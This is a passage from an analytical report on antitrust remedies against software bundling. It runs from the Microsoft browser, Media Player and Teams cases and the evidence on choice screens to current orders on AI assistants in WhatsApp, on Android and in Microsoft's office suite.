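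It is harder to know what Microsoft would have done to Google without antitrust scrutiny. Google became the leading search engine while most people still used Internet Explorer, so it did not need them to abandon Microsoft's browser. If the case helped Google, it probably did so by discouraging Microsoft from using the browser against it.

Hesse said in the 2021 roundtable that the constant scrutiny had slowed Microsoft down and opened the way for other companies. She had worked on the remedy, so she is not a neutral judge of its success. The antitrust lawyer Leah Brannon thought the scrutiny had mattered more than the judgments themselves, which she called "quite weak".

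William Page, who co-wrote the study of the protocols, doubted that any company could have held back innovation on the internet. He agreed with Dave Heiner, a Microsoft lawyer who had replied to the critics in "Microsoft: A Remedial Success?", that nobody can credit the judgments with the rise of Google, Facebook and Amazon, but that the judgments did keep Microsoft from hindering it. Andrew Gavil, who co-wrote a book on the Microsoft cases, thought the prosecution had probably given rivals room to compete, but that they had a chance partly because Microsoft had already missed the importance of the internet.

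Others have defended the judgments for their restraint. Evans, Nichols and Schmalensee argued in 2005 that the remedy struck a reasonable balance between preventing further illegal acts and leaving Microsoft free to compete. Schmalensee had been an expert witness for Microsoft. Page and Childers, who criticised the protocol duty, also thought a court should only restore the conditions that would have existed without the offence. By that standard, the continued dominance of Windows doesn't prove that the remedy failed, because nobody can show that Netscape would have ended that dominance.

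No one can observe how Microsoft would have behaved without prosecution, so this dispute is unlikely to be settled. But a remedy against a bundled assistant might help rival labs even if few users left the assistant, if it made the host's owner more cautious about how it treated those labs.

### Windows without Media Player

The Commission's 2004 decision also ordered Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without Windows Media Player, the music and video program that came with it. Microsoft could not charge less for the full version than for the one without the player, but the Commission did not require the version without it to be cheaper, and Microsoft charged the same for both, according to European Sources Online.

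Microsoft delayed the unbundled version of Windows for more than a year and at one point wanted to call it "Windows XP Reduced Media Edition", according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows XP N Not Catching on in Europe* (2005). The Commission rejected nine of Microsoft's suggested names and chose "Windows XP N" after a survey of consumers, as The Seattle Times reported in *EU regulators nix suggestions, pick "Windows XP N"* (2005).

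Almost nobody bought Windows XP N. When Microsoft appealed against the decision, its lawyers told the court that Europeans had bought 1,787 copies of it and 35.5 million of the full version, according to Internet News' *Microsoft Begins Defense of Self Against EU*. That is about one copy in 20,000. Actual sales may have been even lower, since The Independent's *Microsoft 'like a cobbler banned from selling laces'* described the 1,787 as orders from retailers, some of whom may never have sold their stock. Microsoft's lawyer said that no PC maker had shipped a computer with Windows XP N, and that PC makers' machines accounted for about 90% of Windows sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft Cites 'Errors' by EU Antitrust Panel*. Microsoft was using the figures to argue that the order was pointless, but its UK managing director had already said of retail sales that he would "be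 very surprised if we've sold any", as Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows XP N Stands for No Sales* (2005) reported.

The identical price explains most of this. Suppose a PC maker pays $100 for either version. If it prefers a rival's media player, it can buy the full version and install that player as well. Even a PC maker that dislikes Microsoft's player has no reason to choose the stripped version, which does nothing the full version can't.

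Now suppose the stripped version costs $95. If its customers like a rival's player as much, the PC maker can buy the stripped version, add the rival's player for $3, and save $2 per machine. Thomas Vinje, a lawyer for a group of technology firms that supported the Commission, made a similar argument in 2005, saying that consumer demand was irrelevant because PC makers would have chosen between competing players if the prices had differed.

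Shortly before the order took effect, Ayres and Nalebuff had defended it in *Going Soft on Microsoft?* (2005), arguing that it would hurt Microsoft only if it was guilty. If customers wanted Windows with the player, they would keep buying it and Microsoft would lose nothing. That was correct, but because Windows was the same price with or without the player, Microsoft lost almost nothing even if it was guilty.

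Rival media players had gained ground even though Windows XP N failed, and Pate (2008), a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, took this as a reason to doubt that Microsoft should have lost the case. The rivals' growth shows that the tie had not shut them out, but the tie could still have done harm. In Carlton and colleagues' example, the bundled player cut the rival's profit even though every customer still used the rival's player.

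### Asking users to choose a browser

Opera, a Norwegian browser maker, complained to the European Commission in December 2007 that Microsoft was tying Internet Explorer to Windows. PC makers could install another browser, but only alongside Internet Explorer, according to the *Commission Decision of 16.12.2009* (2009). Microsoft offered to remove Internet Explorer from Windows 7, but the Commission wanted more than another version of Windows with a component removed. In commitments that became binding in December 2009, Microsoft agreed to show European users a browser choice screen for five years.

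The screen offered 12 browsers, but users saw the five best-known first and had to move a slider to find the rest (Reisinger, 2014, *EU Browser Ballot Was Costly for Microsoft in Fines, Market Share*). Makers of the less familiar browsers asked for text or an image telling users there were more, but Microsoft declined.

Then, for more than a year, Windows 7 Service Pack 1 did not direct users to the browser choice screen, and about 28 million computers never showed it. The Commission was slow to notice but eventually fined Microsoft €561 million, or about €20 per computer. Microsoft said the omission was an accident.

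Internet Explorer's share of the European market fell from about 70% in 2009 to under 20% at the end of 2014, while the share of Google's Chrome browser rose from about 10% to 45%. Reisinger gives the choice screen much of the credit. But Google was promoting Chrome heavily worldwide in those years, and comparing shares before and after can't separate the effects of the two. Most of the users Microsoft lost went to Google, already one of the largest technology companies in the world. Opera, whose complaint had started the case, still had a single-digit share.

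### Teams and the price gap

Microsoft included Teams in its office suites from the start. Slack, which made a competing chat application, complained to the Commission in July 2020. By then the pandemic had sent office workers home, and Teams had grown from 20 million daily users in November 2019 to 75 million in April 2020, according to SAMexpert's *Microsoft Regulatory Roundup 2025*. Slack had about 12 million. In December 2020 Salesforce announced that it would buy Slack for $27.7 billion.

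The Commission opened a formal investigation in July 2023. Microsoft began selling suites without Teams in Europe that October and worldwide the following April, but the Commission considered these changes insufficient and formally accused the company in June 2024. Microsoft then offered commitments and, after competitors and customers commented on them, widened the price gap between some suites with and without Teams by 50%. The Commission accepted the revised commitments in September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns*).

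Microsoft's *Evolving our productivity offerings to resolve European competition concerns about Teams* lists how much less its suites must cost without Teams. The minimum discount per user per month is €8 for the main enterprise suites, €3 for most of the business suites that a firm of 300 might buy, and €1 or €1.50 for some of the cheapest plans. Microsoft must also give rivals access to customers' data that is "effectively equivalent" to what Teams gets, and let customers export their messages. The price commitments last seven years, and those on access and data last ten. An independent trustee monitors them, and the Commission can fine Microsoft up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for a breach without having to prove that it broke competition law.

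In November 2025, Microsoft applied the new prices worldwide and resumed selling the enterprise suites with Teams to new customers. According to SAMexpert, one of these suites, Office 365 E3, costs $14.45 without Teams, and Teams costs $8.55 separately, so buying both costs $23, the same as the bundle. Before the change, the version without Teams cost $20.75, only $2.25 less than the bundle.

The gap mainly benefits existing customers of Microsoft's rivals at first. If the engineering firm of 300 employees already uses Slack for chat and video calls, it can drop Teams and save €900 a month without changing how anyone works. If it uses Teams and likes a rival's product equally well, it gains by switching only if the rival charges less than €3 per user, and it also has to retrain its staff. Rivals may be able to capture some of their existing customers' saving by raising prices, which would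 bring them more revenue but no more users.

Discounts can also shrink the price gap. Microsoft must offer European customers the same percentage discount on suites with and without Teams, which stops it from steering them to the bundle with larger discounts. But the $8.55 gap falls to $6.84 for a customer who gets 20% off both versions.

There is little sign that customers have moved. SAMexpert, citing the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reports that about 19 million people a month used the Teams mobile app in the last quarter of 2023, when the first European unbundling began, and about as many in the next quarter. Those figures cover only phones and include no quarter from before the change, and the price gap was still small. In 2024 Teams had between 44% and 53% of the market for such tools and Slack had 18% or 19%. Slack was still gaining users, which analysts attributed to growth in the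 whole market. SAMexpert also said that none of its clients had asked for unbundling.

The wider price gap has been in place for only a year, and many customers have multi-year contracts, although those in Europe can switch at each annual order. buckleyPLANET's *Slack Built the Better Chat, and Teams Won Anyway* (2026), published this December, still treats Teams as the winner among large companies. It attributes the victory to Teams' meetings and IT departments' trust as well as to bundling, and a price gap addresses only the bundling.

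### Slow cases in fast markets

Microsoft's rivals had usually lost a good deal of ground before any remedy arrived.

| Remedy | Case began | Remedy took effect | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| American judgments | May 1998 | November 2002 | Windows 98 shipped with Internet Explorer built in |
| Windows XP N | about 1999 | June 2005 | Microsoft supplied its player with nearly every copy of Windows |
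| Browser choice screen | December 2007 | 2010 | Internet Explorer still had about 70% of the European market in 2009 |
| Teams price gap | July 2020 | November 2025 | Teams reached about 320 million monthly users |

The American case was fast for its size. The trial court decided it two years after it began, and the appeal took about another year. Even so, Kollar-Kotelly compared designing the remedy to "trying to shoe a galloping horse". The choice screen came sooner than the other remedies because Microsoft offered commitments instead of litigating to the end, but the Teams case also ended in commitments and took more than five years.

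Markets for AI assistants may change even faster. Microsoft changed what Copilot Chat includes twice in 2026, so an order based on the bundle offered in spring could be out of date by autumn.

One response is to intervene before all the facts are known. In 1998 the government asked for an injunction to stop Microsoft from shipping Windows 98 with its browser built in. Judge Jackson sped up the trial instead of holding a separate hearing on that request, and the product shipped. Gavil called this "a fateful decision", because the market had shifted by the time the courts ruled. But a judge who issues an early order on thin evidence may forbid a bundle that benefits customers.

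Douglas Melamed, who had been deeply involved in the government's case, suggested relying more on deterrence. If fines and damages were large enough, companies would avoid illegal bundles and the speed of the courts would matter less. Microsoft's experience is not very encouraging. Private lawsuits after the American case ended in settlements worth billions of dollars, and European fines added well over a billion euros. Still, by the Commission's preliminary account, Microsoft was tying Teams to its office suite by April 2019 at the latest.

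## How many users change when they are asked to choose

Internet Explorer's decline in Europe had two possible causes, the browser choice screen and the worldwide growth of rival browsers. Researchers separate them by comparing countries that had a screen with countries that didn't. If a browser loses 12 percentage points of market share in countries with a screen and 10 in similar countries without one, the screen probably accounts for the 2-point difference.

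Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, made this comparison for the Windows screen. He used figures from StatCounter, a company that counts page views on more than 1.5 million websites, and estimated from trends in other high-income countries what Internet Explorer's European share would have been without the screen. He found that the screen cut Internet Explorer's share by 2.1 percentage points over one year, with the true figure probably between 0.6 and 3.6. Reisinger had credited the screen with much of the browser's fall of about 50 points. The estimate covers only one of the screen's five years, but it makes that view unlikely.

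### Browsers on phones

Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law on the conduct of the largest platforms, has required browser choice screens on Apple's iOS and Google's Android. Vasquez Duque compared the EU with other high-income countries up to early 2025 and found that the law reduced Google's share of searches by 0.56 percentage points and Chrome's browser share by 1.8 points. Firefox and Opera gained the most among rival browsers, but less than half a point each. He concluded that forcing people to choose typically changes the behaviour of no more than 2% of them.

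Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, seem to have found the opposite. They compared weekly counts of Firefox's daily users in the 27 EU countries and 43 others from 2022 to 2025. Starting 15 months after the law took effect, Firefox use was 113% higher on iOS and 12% higher on Android than it would have been without the screens. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, benefits if regulators believe that choice screens work. It supplied the data, employs two of the seven authors, and had paid for an earlier project by four of the others. Still, Firefox use followed broadly similar trends inside and outside the EU until March 2024 and diverged just afterwards, which is hard to explain without the screens.

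The two results agree once both are expressed in percentage points of the market. If 10 of every 1,000 iPhone owners use Firefox, a 113% rise brings the number to about 21, a gain of 1.1 points. On Android, a 12% rise from the same starting share adds about a tenth of a point. Akesson and colleagues put the rise for iOS and Android together at 26%, or about a quarter of a point on the same assumption, which fits Vasquez Duque's finding of less than half a point. The 1% starting share is only an illustration, but the absolute numbers are small too. Firefox averaged about 870,000 daily users on iOS in the EU over the four years, so doubling its use there probably added fewer than a million.

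A loss of that size would barely affect Apple, but the matching gain doubles the iPhone business of a company as small as Mozilla. Safari may also have lost more than one point, because the Firefox figures leave out everyone who switched from Safari to other browsers on the list.

Another weakness of Vasquez Duque's 2% rule is that it is based on changes in the whole market, which includes many people who never saw a choice screen. Android showed the screen mainly on new or reset phones, and only if Chrome was the default. Apple showed it to everyone who opened Safari after updating their phone. Akesson and colleagues made a rough correction using a survey in which 36% of smartphone owners planned to buy a new phone within a year. If 36% of Android users saw the screen, a 12% rise overall means a rise of about 33% among those who saw it. If owners of Samsung phones, about half of the total,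 never saw it because some of those phones have a different default browser, the rise among those who did see it was 68%.

Even 68% is well below 113%, so other differences probably mattered. Apple's first screen had a "Not Now" button, which left Safari in place. In December 2024 a new version of iOS removed the button, made people scroll through the whole list before choosing, and showed the screen again to those who still had Safari as their default. It also put a newly downloaded browser in Safari's place in the row of icons at the bottom of the home screen, whereas most Android phones kept Chrome there whatever the owner had chosen. Firefox's gain on iOS stayed between 55% and 60% for most of 2024 and was 98% three months after the update. Apple made these changes together, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from removing the button.

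### Search engines in Europe, Russia and Turkey

Larger shifts have happened in search. Competition authorities in Europe, Russia and Turkey acted against contracts that led phone makers to install Google as the default search engine. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, found that the remedies cut Google's share by less than 1 percentage point in the European Economic Area (the EU plus three neighbours) and by more than 10 points in both Russia and Turkey. They compared Google's monthly share of mobile search in each place, again using StatCounter data, with its share in countries without a remedy.

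The European screen appeared from March 2020, only on new Android devices, and offered four search engines. Google always had one place, and rivals bid for the other three, so the strongest local competitor was often missing. Russia's screen reached all Android users, through an update to existing phones in April 2017 and on new phones from August. The only options were Google, Mail.ru and Yandex, a Russian search engine that already had about 30% of mobile searches. By July 2019, Yandex and Google had nearly equal shares.

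The strength of the rival on the screen probably mattered more than the number of people who saw it. In a 2023 version of the paper, Decarolis and colleagues estimated that Google would have lost about 3 points if all Android users in Europe had seen the screen, which is still far less than it lost in Russia, where the rival was Yandex. Across the three remedies, a search engine gained about 0.4 points more on phones for each extra point of its desktop share, which the economists treated as a sign of how well known it was. They also scored each search engine on how well it protected users' privacy, and the scores made no detectable difference. If people choose assistants in the same way, a careful lab that few of them have heard of would gain little from a choice screen.

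Adding a well-known rival to the list may not be enough to reduce Google's share. The 2023 version predicted that Google would lose about 3 points if the European screen always included its biggest local rival. In September 2021 Google dropped the auction and began showing up to 12 search engines, always including the five most popular in each country. Decarolis and colleagues report in an online appendix that Google's share did not respond. No rival in Europe was nearly as popular as Yandex was in Russia.

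Turkey had no choice screen, but its competition authority ordered Google to stop requiring phone makers to set Google Search as the default, and banned payments that would have the same effect. Google had revised its contracts by January 2020, and in May Yandex announced that it had become the default on phones made by Huawei, one of the largest makers. Yandex's share of mobile searches in Turkey rose from 2.8% in the 18 months before the contracts began to change to 12.2% in the 18 months after.

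The ban on payments may have been decisive. The European Commission had also made Google separate its apps, so that from October 2018 phone makers could license Google's app store without installing its search engine or Chrome. Google's share did not visibly change, and Decarolis and colleagues suspect this was because Google could still pay phone makers to install both.

Vasquez Duque objects that the Russian and Turkish results are little evidence about choice screens, since Turkey didn't use one and Russia combined its screen with several other measures. He adds that Yandex may have benefited from being a national champion, and that Huawei was under US export restrictions at the time. Decarolis and colleagues tested whether a rise in anti-American feeling could explain Google's losses and found no sign that the two coincided. That test does not rule out an effect from the export restrictions,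 which gave Huawei a separate reason to seek a partner outside the United States. Google also removed its shopping comparison service from Turkish search in 2020, which made its product worse. The Turkish figure therefore overstates what new contract terms would do alone. But a change of contract could move 10 points only because one phone maker sets the default for millions of people.

An American court has since adopted a weaker form of the Turkish approach in the US government's search case against Google. It refused to require a choice screen, according to the California Lawyers Association. It let Google keep paying for default positions but limited the agreements to one year (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, *Competition by Design*, 2026). The limit also covers deals for the Gemini app, according to the legal blog Terms.law (*Default Search After the Google Remedies Decision*, 2025). Phone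 makers can now reconsider their defaults each year, but Google can still outbid its rivals.

### Why people stay with Google

A neutral screen may move so few people because they prefer Google. To test this, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment, reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. They recruited Americans who used Chrome or Microsoft Edge on a computer, recorded their searches through a browser extension, and analysed the 1,461 who kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them mainly used Google.

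The researchers asked some Google users which search engine they wanted as their default and helped them set it. Only 1.2% chose Microsoft's Bing. They offered others $10 to use Bing for two weeks and then asked them to choose. Of the 58% who switched for the money, a third stayed with Bing when the payments ended. People willing to try Bing may have been more open to it from the start, so a fairer comparison includes those who refused the offer. At the end of the experiment, Bing had 22% of the searches of everyone who received an offer, compared with 2.5% for those who had only been asked to choose. When the researchers asked people why they had stayed, two thirds said Bing was better than they had expected.

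A third group got $10 to make Bing their default for two days, with no reminder to change back. Two months later, those who accepted were still doing 46% of their searches on Bing. Some had come to prefer it, but slightly more said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort.

Allcott and colleagues used these results to model the US desktop market and simulate several remedies. In the table, the gain or loss is the average change in value to each user per year.

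| Simulated change | Google's share among Chrome users | Google's share among all users | Gain or loss per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 88.9% | – |
| Choice screen when Chrome is installed | 97.3% | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing as default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 81.8% | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Bing as permanent default | 54.2% | 50.1% | –$72.93 |
| Everyone attentive, well informed and able to switch at no cost | 82.0% | 75.8% | +$5.92 |

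These figures give rough values for *h*, the share of users whom a bundle holds, and *r*, the share of those whom a remedy releases. If Chrome users knew both search engines well and paid attention, Google would have 82% of them instead of 98.7%. Google's default and users' unfamiliarity with Bing together hold the difference, so *h* is about 17% of its Chrome users. A choice screen lowers Google's share by 1.4 points, so *r* is only 8%. If everyone used Bing for two weeks before seeing the screen, *r* would be close to 100%.

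Making Bing the permanent default moves far more people to Bing, but most of the additional users prefer Google and fail to switch back. A large shift in market share is therefore weak evidence that a remedy has let people use the product they prefer. The model also suggests that making Google share its search data with Bing would have almost no effect, because few people would find out that Bing had improved. Allcott and colleagues consider that result more speculative than the others.

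The experiment covered only desktop and laptop computers, and the participants, who take online surveys for money, were younger and better educated than most Americans. Three of the five economists once worked at Microsoft Research, one has consulted for Google in litigation, and Microsoft provided data from Bing. Kandula and colleagues have designed a larger experiment that also covers iPhones. Some participants get a list with Google at the bottom, others get a list without Google, and the researchers check later whether people have kept the change. They were still collecting data when they described the experiment.

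The CMA's latest proposal for Google search in Britain has several features that seem to make a difference. People would choose a search provider when they first set up an Android phone or open Chrome, and a prompt would ask them again every year, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Faces UK Push To Put AI Assistants on Android, Chrome Choice Screens* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*, adds that Chrome users on iPhones and desktop computers could not skip the screen, and that there would be a "test-drive" of at least a week. The test-drive resembles the two weeks of Bing in the simulation, except that the simulated remedy gives the rival to everyone. A trial that began only after somebody picked a rival would miss the people who don't yet know they would like it.

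### From search engines to assistants

None of these studies measured AI assistants, and the effect on them could be larger or smaller. Most people who see a search screen choose Google because they like it. A bundled assistant may be less popular than its best-known rival, in which case a choice screen would move users away from the bundled assistant. Allcott and colleagues also asked Bing users, most of whom had it as the default in Edge, to choose a search engine, and 14% switched to Google. That is more than ten times the rate in the other direction, although the group had only 32 people. If most people who have Copilot would rather use ChatGPT, the 14% is a better guide than the 1.2%. The effect could still be small, since Internet Explorer was widely disliked and lost only about 2 points to the choice screen.

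People have had two decades to get used to Google and only a few years to get used to any assistant, so their assistant habits should be easier to change. But Bing gained from a trial because Google users knew so little about it, whereas many office workers have already tried ChatGPT at home. They would learn more from a trial of something they can't test there, such as a rival assistant that can search their employer's emails and drawings.

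Using several assistants at once is also easy. The Google users in the experiment made 98% of their searches on Google, so a new default affected nearly all their searching. But someone who strongly prefers Claude may already have it open next to Copilot. The bundle isn't keeping that person from Claude, so a remedy can't free them to use it. Another person might pick ChatGPT from a list and go on using Copilot inside Excel because it is there. Whether that counts as a switch depends on the measure. Mozilla counts a copy of Firefox once on any day it runs, while StatCounter counts every page viewed, so someone who opens Firefox briefly each day could look like a full convert in Mozilla's figures and hardly appear in StatCounter's.

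Price puts rival assistants at a disadvantage that rival search engines don't face. Search engines are free, so people on a choice screen choose between them only on quality and habit. Allcott and colleagues found that $1 was enough to get 31% of Google users to use Bing for two weeks, which means many people are close to indifferent between the two. With such people, a bundled assistant at no extra charge has an advantage over any rival that costs a few pounds a month. A choice screen that didn't change prices would not remove that advantage.

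### When an administrator chooses

If the engineering firm's 300 employees each chose their own assistant and switched at the same rate as the Google users in the experiment, about four would leave Copilot. At the Bing users' rate, 42 would. But the IT manager decides which assistants may open the firm's files, so for work that uses those files, probably either all 300 would switch or none would.

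There is hardly any evidence on how administrators respond to defaults. Allcott and colleagues think their participants did not sign up on employer-managed computers, and that they may therefore have underestimated how hard it is to switch away from a default set by an institution. An IT manager is probably less likely to forget to reconsider a default than someone choosing a search engine at home, because contracts come up for renewal and comparing suppliers is part of the job. But switching takes more work, including a security review and staff retraining. SAMexpert's clients had good reason to pay attention to the price of Teams, but none asked to buy the suite without it.

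An administrator is more like Huawei than like the owner of a Huawei phone, because both respond to contract terms and can switch many users with one decision. A regulator that wanted to influence administrators would do better to change prices, licences and access to data than to show employees a list of assistants they may not be allowed to install. The comparison has limits, because search engines pay phone makers to be the default, while the engineering firm pays for its assistant and faces the consequences if the assistant leaks a client's drawings.

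Very small firms have no IT manager, and an owner who sets up the office computers probably behaves much like a consumer. Choice screens might therefore work for a business of five people but not for one of 5,000. Choi and colleagues expected ties to be most powerful among individuals and small businesses, so a screen would at least reach the customers a bundle is most likely to keep.

Administrators can opt out of the 9 December switch to Claude models in Copilot. If Microsoft published the number who do, it would be the first large measurement of how often administrators override a default for an AI product.

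## Orders now aimed at AI assistants

Authorities in Europe and the United States have already imposed rules on AI assistants, but so far on phones and in a messaging app, not in office software. Most of these rules give rivals access to the product that hosts the assistant and let the owner keep its own assistant there. The British case against Microsoft could go further by changing what an office subscription includes, but the CMA has not yet imposed any rules in that case.

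| Measure | Stage | Host product | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp order (EU) | Ordered June 2026 | Messaging app | Open access |
| Android measures (EU) | Ordered July 2026 | Phone operating system | Open access |
| Google search judgment (US) | Ordered September 2025, then appealed | Phones and browsers | Separate Gemini from other Google apps in contracts, limit paid defaults |
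| Google search choice (UK) | Revised proposal September 2026 | Android and Chrome | Limit defaults |
| Microsoft business software (UK) | Designation proposed October 2026 | Office suite, Windows and others | Possibly all three |
| Microsoft and Amazon clouds (UK) | Voluntary steps since March 2026 | Cloud services | Make it cheaper to use several clouds |

All of these measures apply to the host product or to the contracts that place an assistant in it. None restricts which lab's model an assistant uses. Microsoft could accept every rule the CMA is considering and still decide alone whether Copilot runs on OpenAI's models or Anthropic's.

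### WhatsApp

Until January 2026, people could use ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke inside WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition* (2026). Their developers used the WhatsApp Business API, which lets firms exchange automated messages with customers. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose assistants from the API, and from 15 January only Meta AI remained. Poke's developer complained to the European Commission, as did the French startup Agentik and a Spanish rival, GDN Online reported. The Commission opened an investigation in December and brought charges two months later.

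In March Meta let the rivals back in for a fee. The Commission concluded that the fee had the same effect as the ban, according to Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026), a law firm's account of the case. Even a small fee can keep out a rival whose assistant is free. To take invented figures, suppose the rival earns 50 cents a month from each user. If a user sends 200 messages a month and Meta charges one cent for each, the rival pays €2 and loses €1.50 on that user. The rival could start charging users, but Meta pays no such fee itself and would still offer Meta AI free in the same app.

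On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore access on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, when access was free. Meta had five working days to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026). The order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation.

Meta objected that it should not have to give competitors free access to a paid product, according to The Next Web's *The EU just ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back*. The objection has some merit, since carrying messages costs money and the rivals are businesses too. A permanent order would probably have to determine a fair price. The interim order avoids the question by restoring a price that Meta itself had chosen.

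Restoring the old terms also avoids the problem that made the American protocol licences fail, which was that Microsoft had to write documentation its competitors could use. Rivals' assistants had already been running on the WhatsApp connection for months, so anyone can check compliance by sending ChatGPT a message on WhatsApp.

The Commission acted much faster than in any of the Microsoft cases. It issued the order less than five months after the ban took effect, whereas the present price gap for Teams came more than five years after Slack complained. The Commission could act this quickly because EU law allows provisional orders during an investigation to prevent "serious and irreparable harm to competition", as Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* (2026) explains. It had hardly used this power before. In the European Commission's (2026) announcement of the order,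 its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said that in fast-moving markets competition can be lost long before a final decision.

An early order can be a mistake, because the authority has not finished gathering evidence, but a mistake here would do fairly little harm. If the Commission eventually clears Meta, the company can charge again and will have lost some months of fees. If Meta had kept the ban and the Commission had found it illegal three years later, some of the smaller assistants might have disappeared by then.

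The order does not change Meta AI's place in WhatsApp. WhatsApp does not show users a list of assistants, so a person who wants ChatGPT there has to know it is available and start a chat with it. The experiments with Google users suggest that few people make such a change unprompted. Many of those who would can already use the ChatGPT app on the same phone. The order therefore probably matters most to companies like Poke's developer, which have few other cheap ways to reach so many people.

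### Phones and search

A month after the WhatsApp order, the Commission issued binding measures meant to give rival assistants a level playing field on Android, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* (2026), another law firm's analysis. It used the DMA, the law behind the browser screens on phones. Under ordinary competition law, which it used against Meta, the Commission has to show that a dominant company has abused its position. Under the DMA, it designates a company as a "gatekeeper" for a particular service, and the company must then meet a fixed list of duties whether or not anyone has proved harm. One duty is to give other companies free access to the operating system features that the gatekeeper's own services use. In January 2026, the Commission began spelling out what this means for the Android features on which Gemini relies.

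Such features matter because much of an assistant's usefulness on a phone depends on what the operating system lets it do. An assistant that answers to a spoken phrase and can act inside other apps saves its user more effort than one that can only chat in its own window. If only Gemini can do these things, a rival may lose users even if its model is better. Google objects to giving other companies the same capabilities mainly on security grounds.

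The DMA also covers defaults for assistants, but more narrowly than for browsers. A gatekeeper must show a choice screen for virtual assistants only if the Commission has listed that gatekeeper's own assistant as a service the law covers. The Commission listed search engines and browsers but no assistants when it named the first gatekeepers in September 2023, so European users have had choice screens for browsers since 2024 but not for assistants.

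In the United States, the rules for Gemini come from a case about search. Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, partly through contracts that made its search engine the default on phones and in browsers. Google has similarly been paying Samsung since January 2025 to install Gemini on Samsung phones, a Google executive testified at the remedies hearing.

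Mehta's remedy of September 2025 therefore covers Gemini as well as search. Google may not withhold its app store from phone makers that decline to install Gemini, and it may not stop phone makers from carrying rival AI products. It can still pay for Gemini's placement on phones, but only in deals of up to one year. The remedy comes closer to separating products than either European order, because it breaks a link between the app store and the assistant. The Commission's 2018 Android order also separated Google's apps and banned payments for installing its search engine exclusively, but Google could still pay for non-exclusive installation, and its share of searches did not visibly change. Phone makers may be more open to rivals' offers this time, because few of their customers are as attached to an assistant as they are to Google Search. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government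 cross-appealed in February.

The CMA has gone furthest on defaults. According to its *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets*, it imposed three conduct requirements on Google's search business in June 2026, and in September it began consulting on updated proposals for another, on user choice, which includes the yearly prompts and test-drive. Rijo reported that AI assistants could appear on the list alongside search engines. But the screen concerns search, so someone who chose ChatGPT there might still find that the phone's own assistant was Gemini. For phones more generally, the CMA says only that it is monitoring AI adoption and will consider whether to do more.

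### Microsoft's office suite

The CMA's proposed decision of 16 October would not by itself change anything for the 300-employee engineering firm. Even after designation, each rule would need its own evidence and public consultation.

To designate Microsoft, the CMA must look at least five years ahead and find that the company has substantial, lasting market power. It must also find that Microsoft holds a position of strategic significance, for example because of its great size or its ability to extend its power into other markets. Woollacott reported that in October the CMA attributed Microsoft's strength to the difficulty of switching, which it said came partly from commercial practices and partly from how well Microsoft's products work together.

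If the CMA goes ahead, it will have more freedom than the Commission had over Teams. It can make a rule to prevent harm without finding that anyone has already been harmed, but it must show that the rule would be effective and proportionate. It may instead accept voluntary commitments, which would be quicker.

The CMA's roadmap, published with the proposed decision, lists areas where it may act, including AI features in productivity tools, communication and collaboration applications, interoperability, security software and the licensing of Microsoft's products on rival clouds, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). The CMA had described in May what such rules might do. A rule on bundling could require Microsoft to give customers a meaningful choice between packages with and without a product, including when it adds a new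 AI tool to their existing subscription. Another could stop Microsoft from using set-up screens, buttons and prompts that steer people to its own products. Interoperability rules could give rivals fairer access to technical interfaces.

Consultation closed on 13 November, and the CMA published the responses on 2 December. Google supported designation and cited the Commission's 2004 order on Windows servers and the Teams settlement as reasons to act quickly. The server order is an odd example to cite for speed, since Microsoft was still paying fines for failing to comply two years later. Google also has its own interest in designation, because the rules would bind only Microsoft, while Google's Workspace suite includes Gemini in the same way that Microsoft 365 includes Copilot Chat. Microsoft replied that customers choose its products for their value and can use alternatives alongside them,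 and that commercial success is not evidence of entrenched power.

The two sides set out their arguments about assistants more fully in June, just after the CMA opened the case. They disagree on three main points, and the CMA could settle at least one by testing.

Microsoft and an anonymous provider of AI services disagree about whether rival AI products get the same access to data as Copilot. Microsoft (2026) told the CMA that customers can connect AI products from Google, Anthropic, Salesforce and others to its software through the same interfaces that Microsoft itself uses. It also supports the Model Context Protocol, an open standard created by Anthropic for connecting AI agents to data and tools. The provider said that Copilot can do things the ordinary interface doesn't support, including reasoning about Teams meetings, handling protected documents, seeing what is open in an Office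 application and using the map of who works with whom. It said some of this is available through other routes, but those may require a Copilot licence.

The CMA could give Copilot and a rival agent the same task in the same firm's account, such as finding every promise made to a client in last month's meetings, and see whether the rival can reach the same material. The provider also proposed a rule that would make such tests largely unnecessary: Microsoft could build Copilot only on interfaces that are open to everyone. If Microsoft already does this, the rule would require little change. If it doesn't, it would have to improve the public interfaces or make Copilot worse. The Commission recommended a similar approach to Apple, whose own products would then suffer from any flaw in the interfaces it offers others.

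This rule would be easier to enforce than the old duty to document protocols, because Microsoft would have a commercial reason to keep the interfaces good. But it would delay new Copilot features. Microsoft could not release one until it had built a public interface to support it, and opening an interface safely to hundreds of companies takes longer than connecting two of its own products.

Microsoft and the anonymous provider also disagree about whether there is a bundle at all. Microsoft described Copilot as an "admin-controlled and optional paid add-on". That is true of the full Copilot, but the provider was complaining about the free Copilot Chat, so a rule against bundling would mainly affect Copilot Chat. According to the provider, the free version introduces staff to Copilot before their employer has considered any other assistant, and then leads customers towards the paid one.

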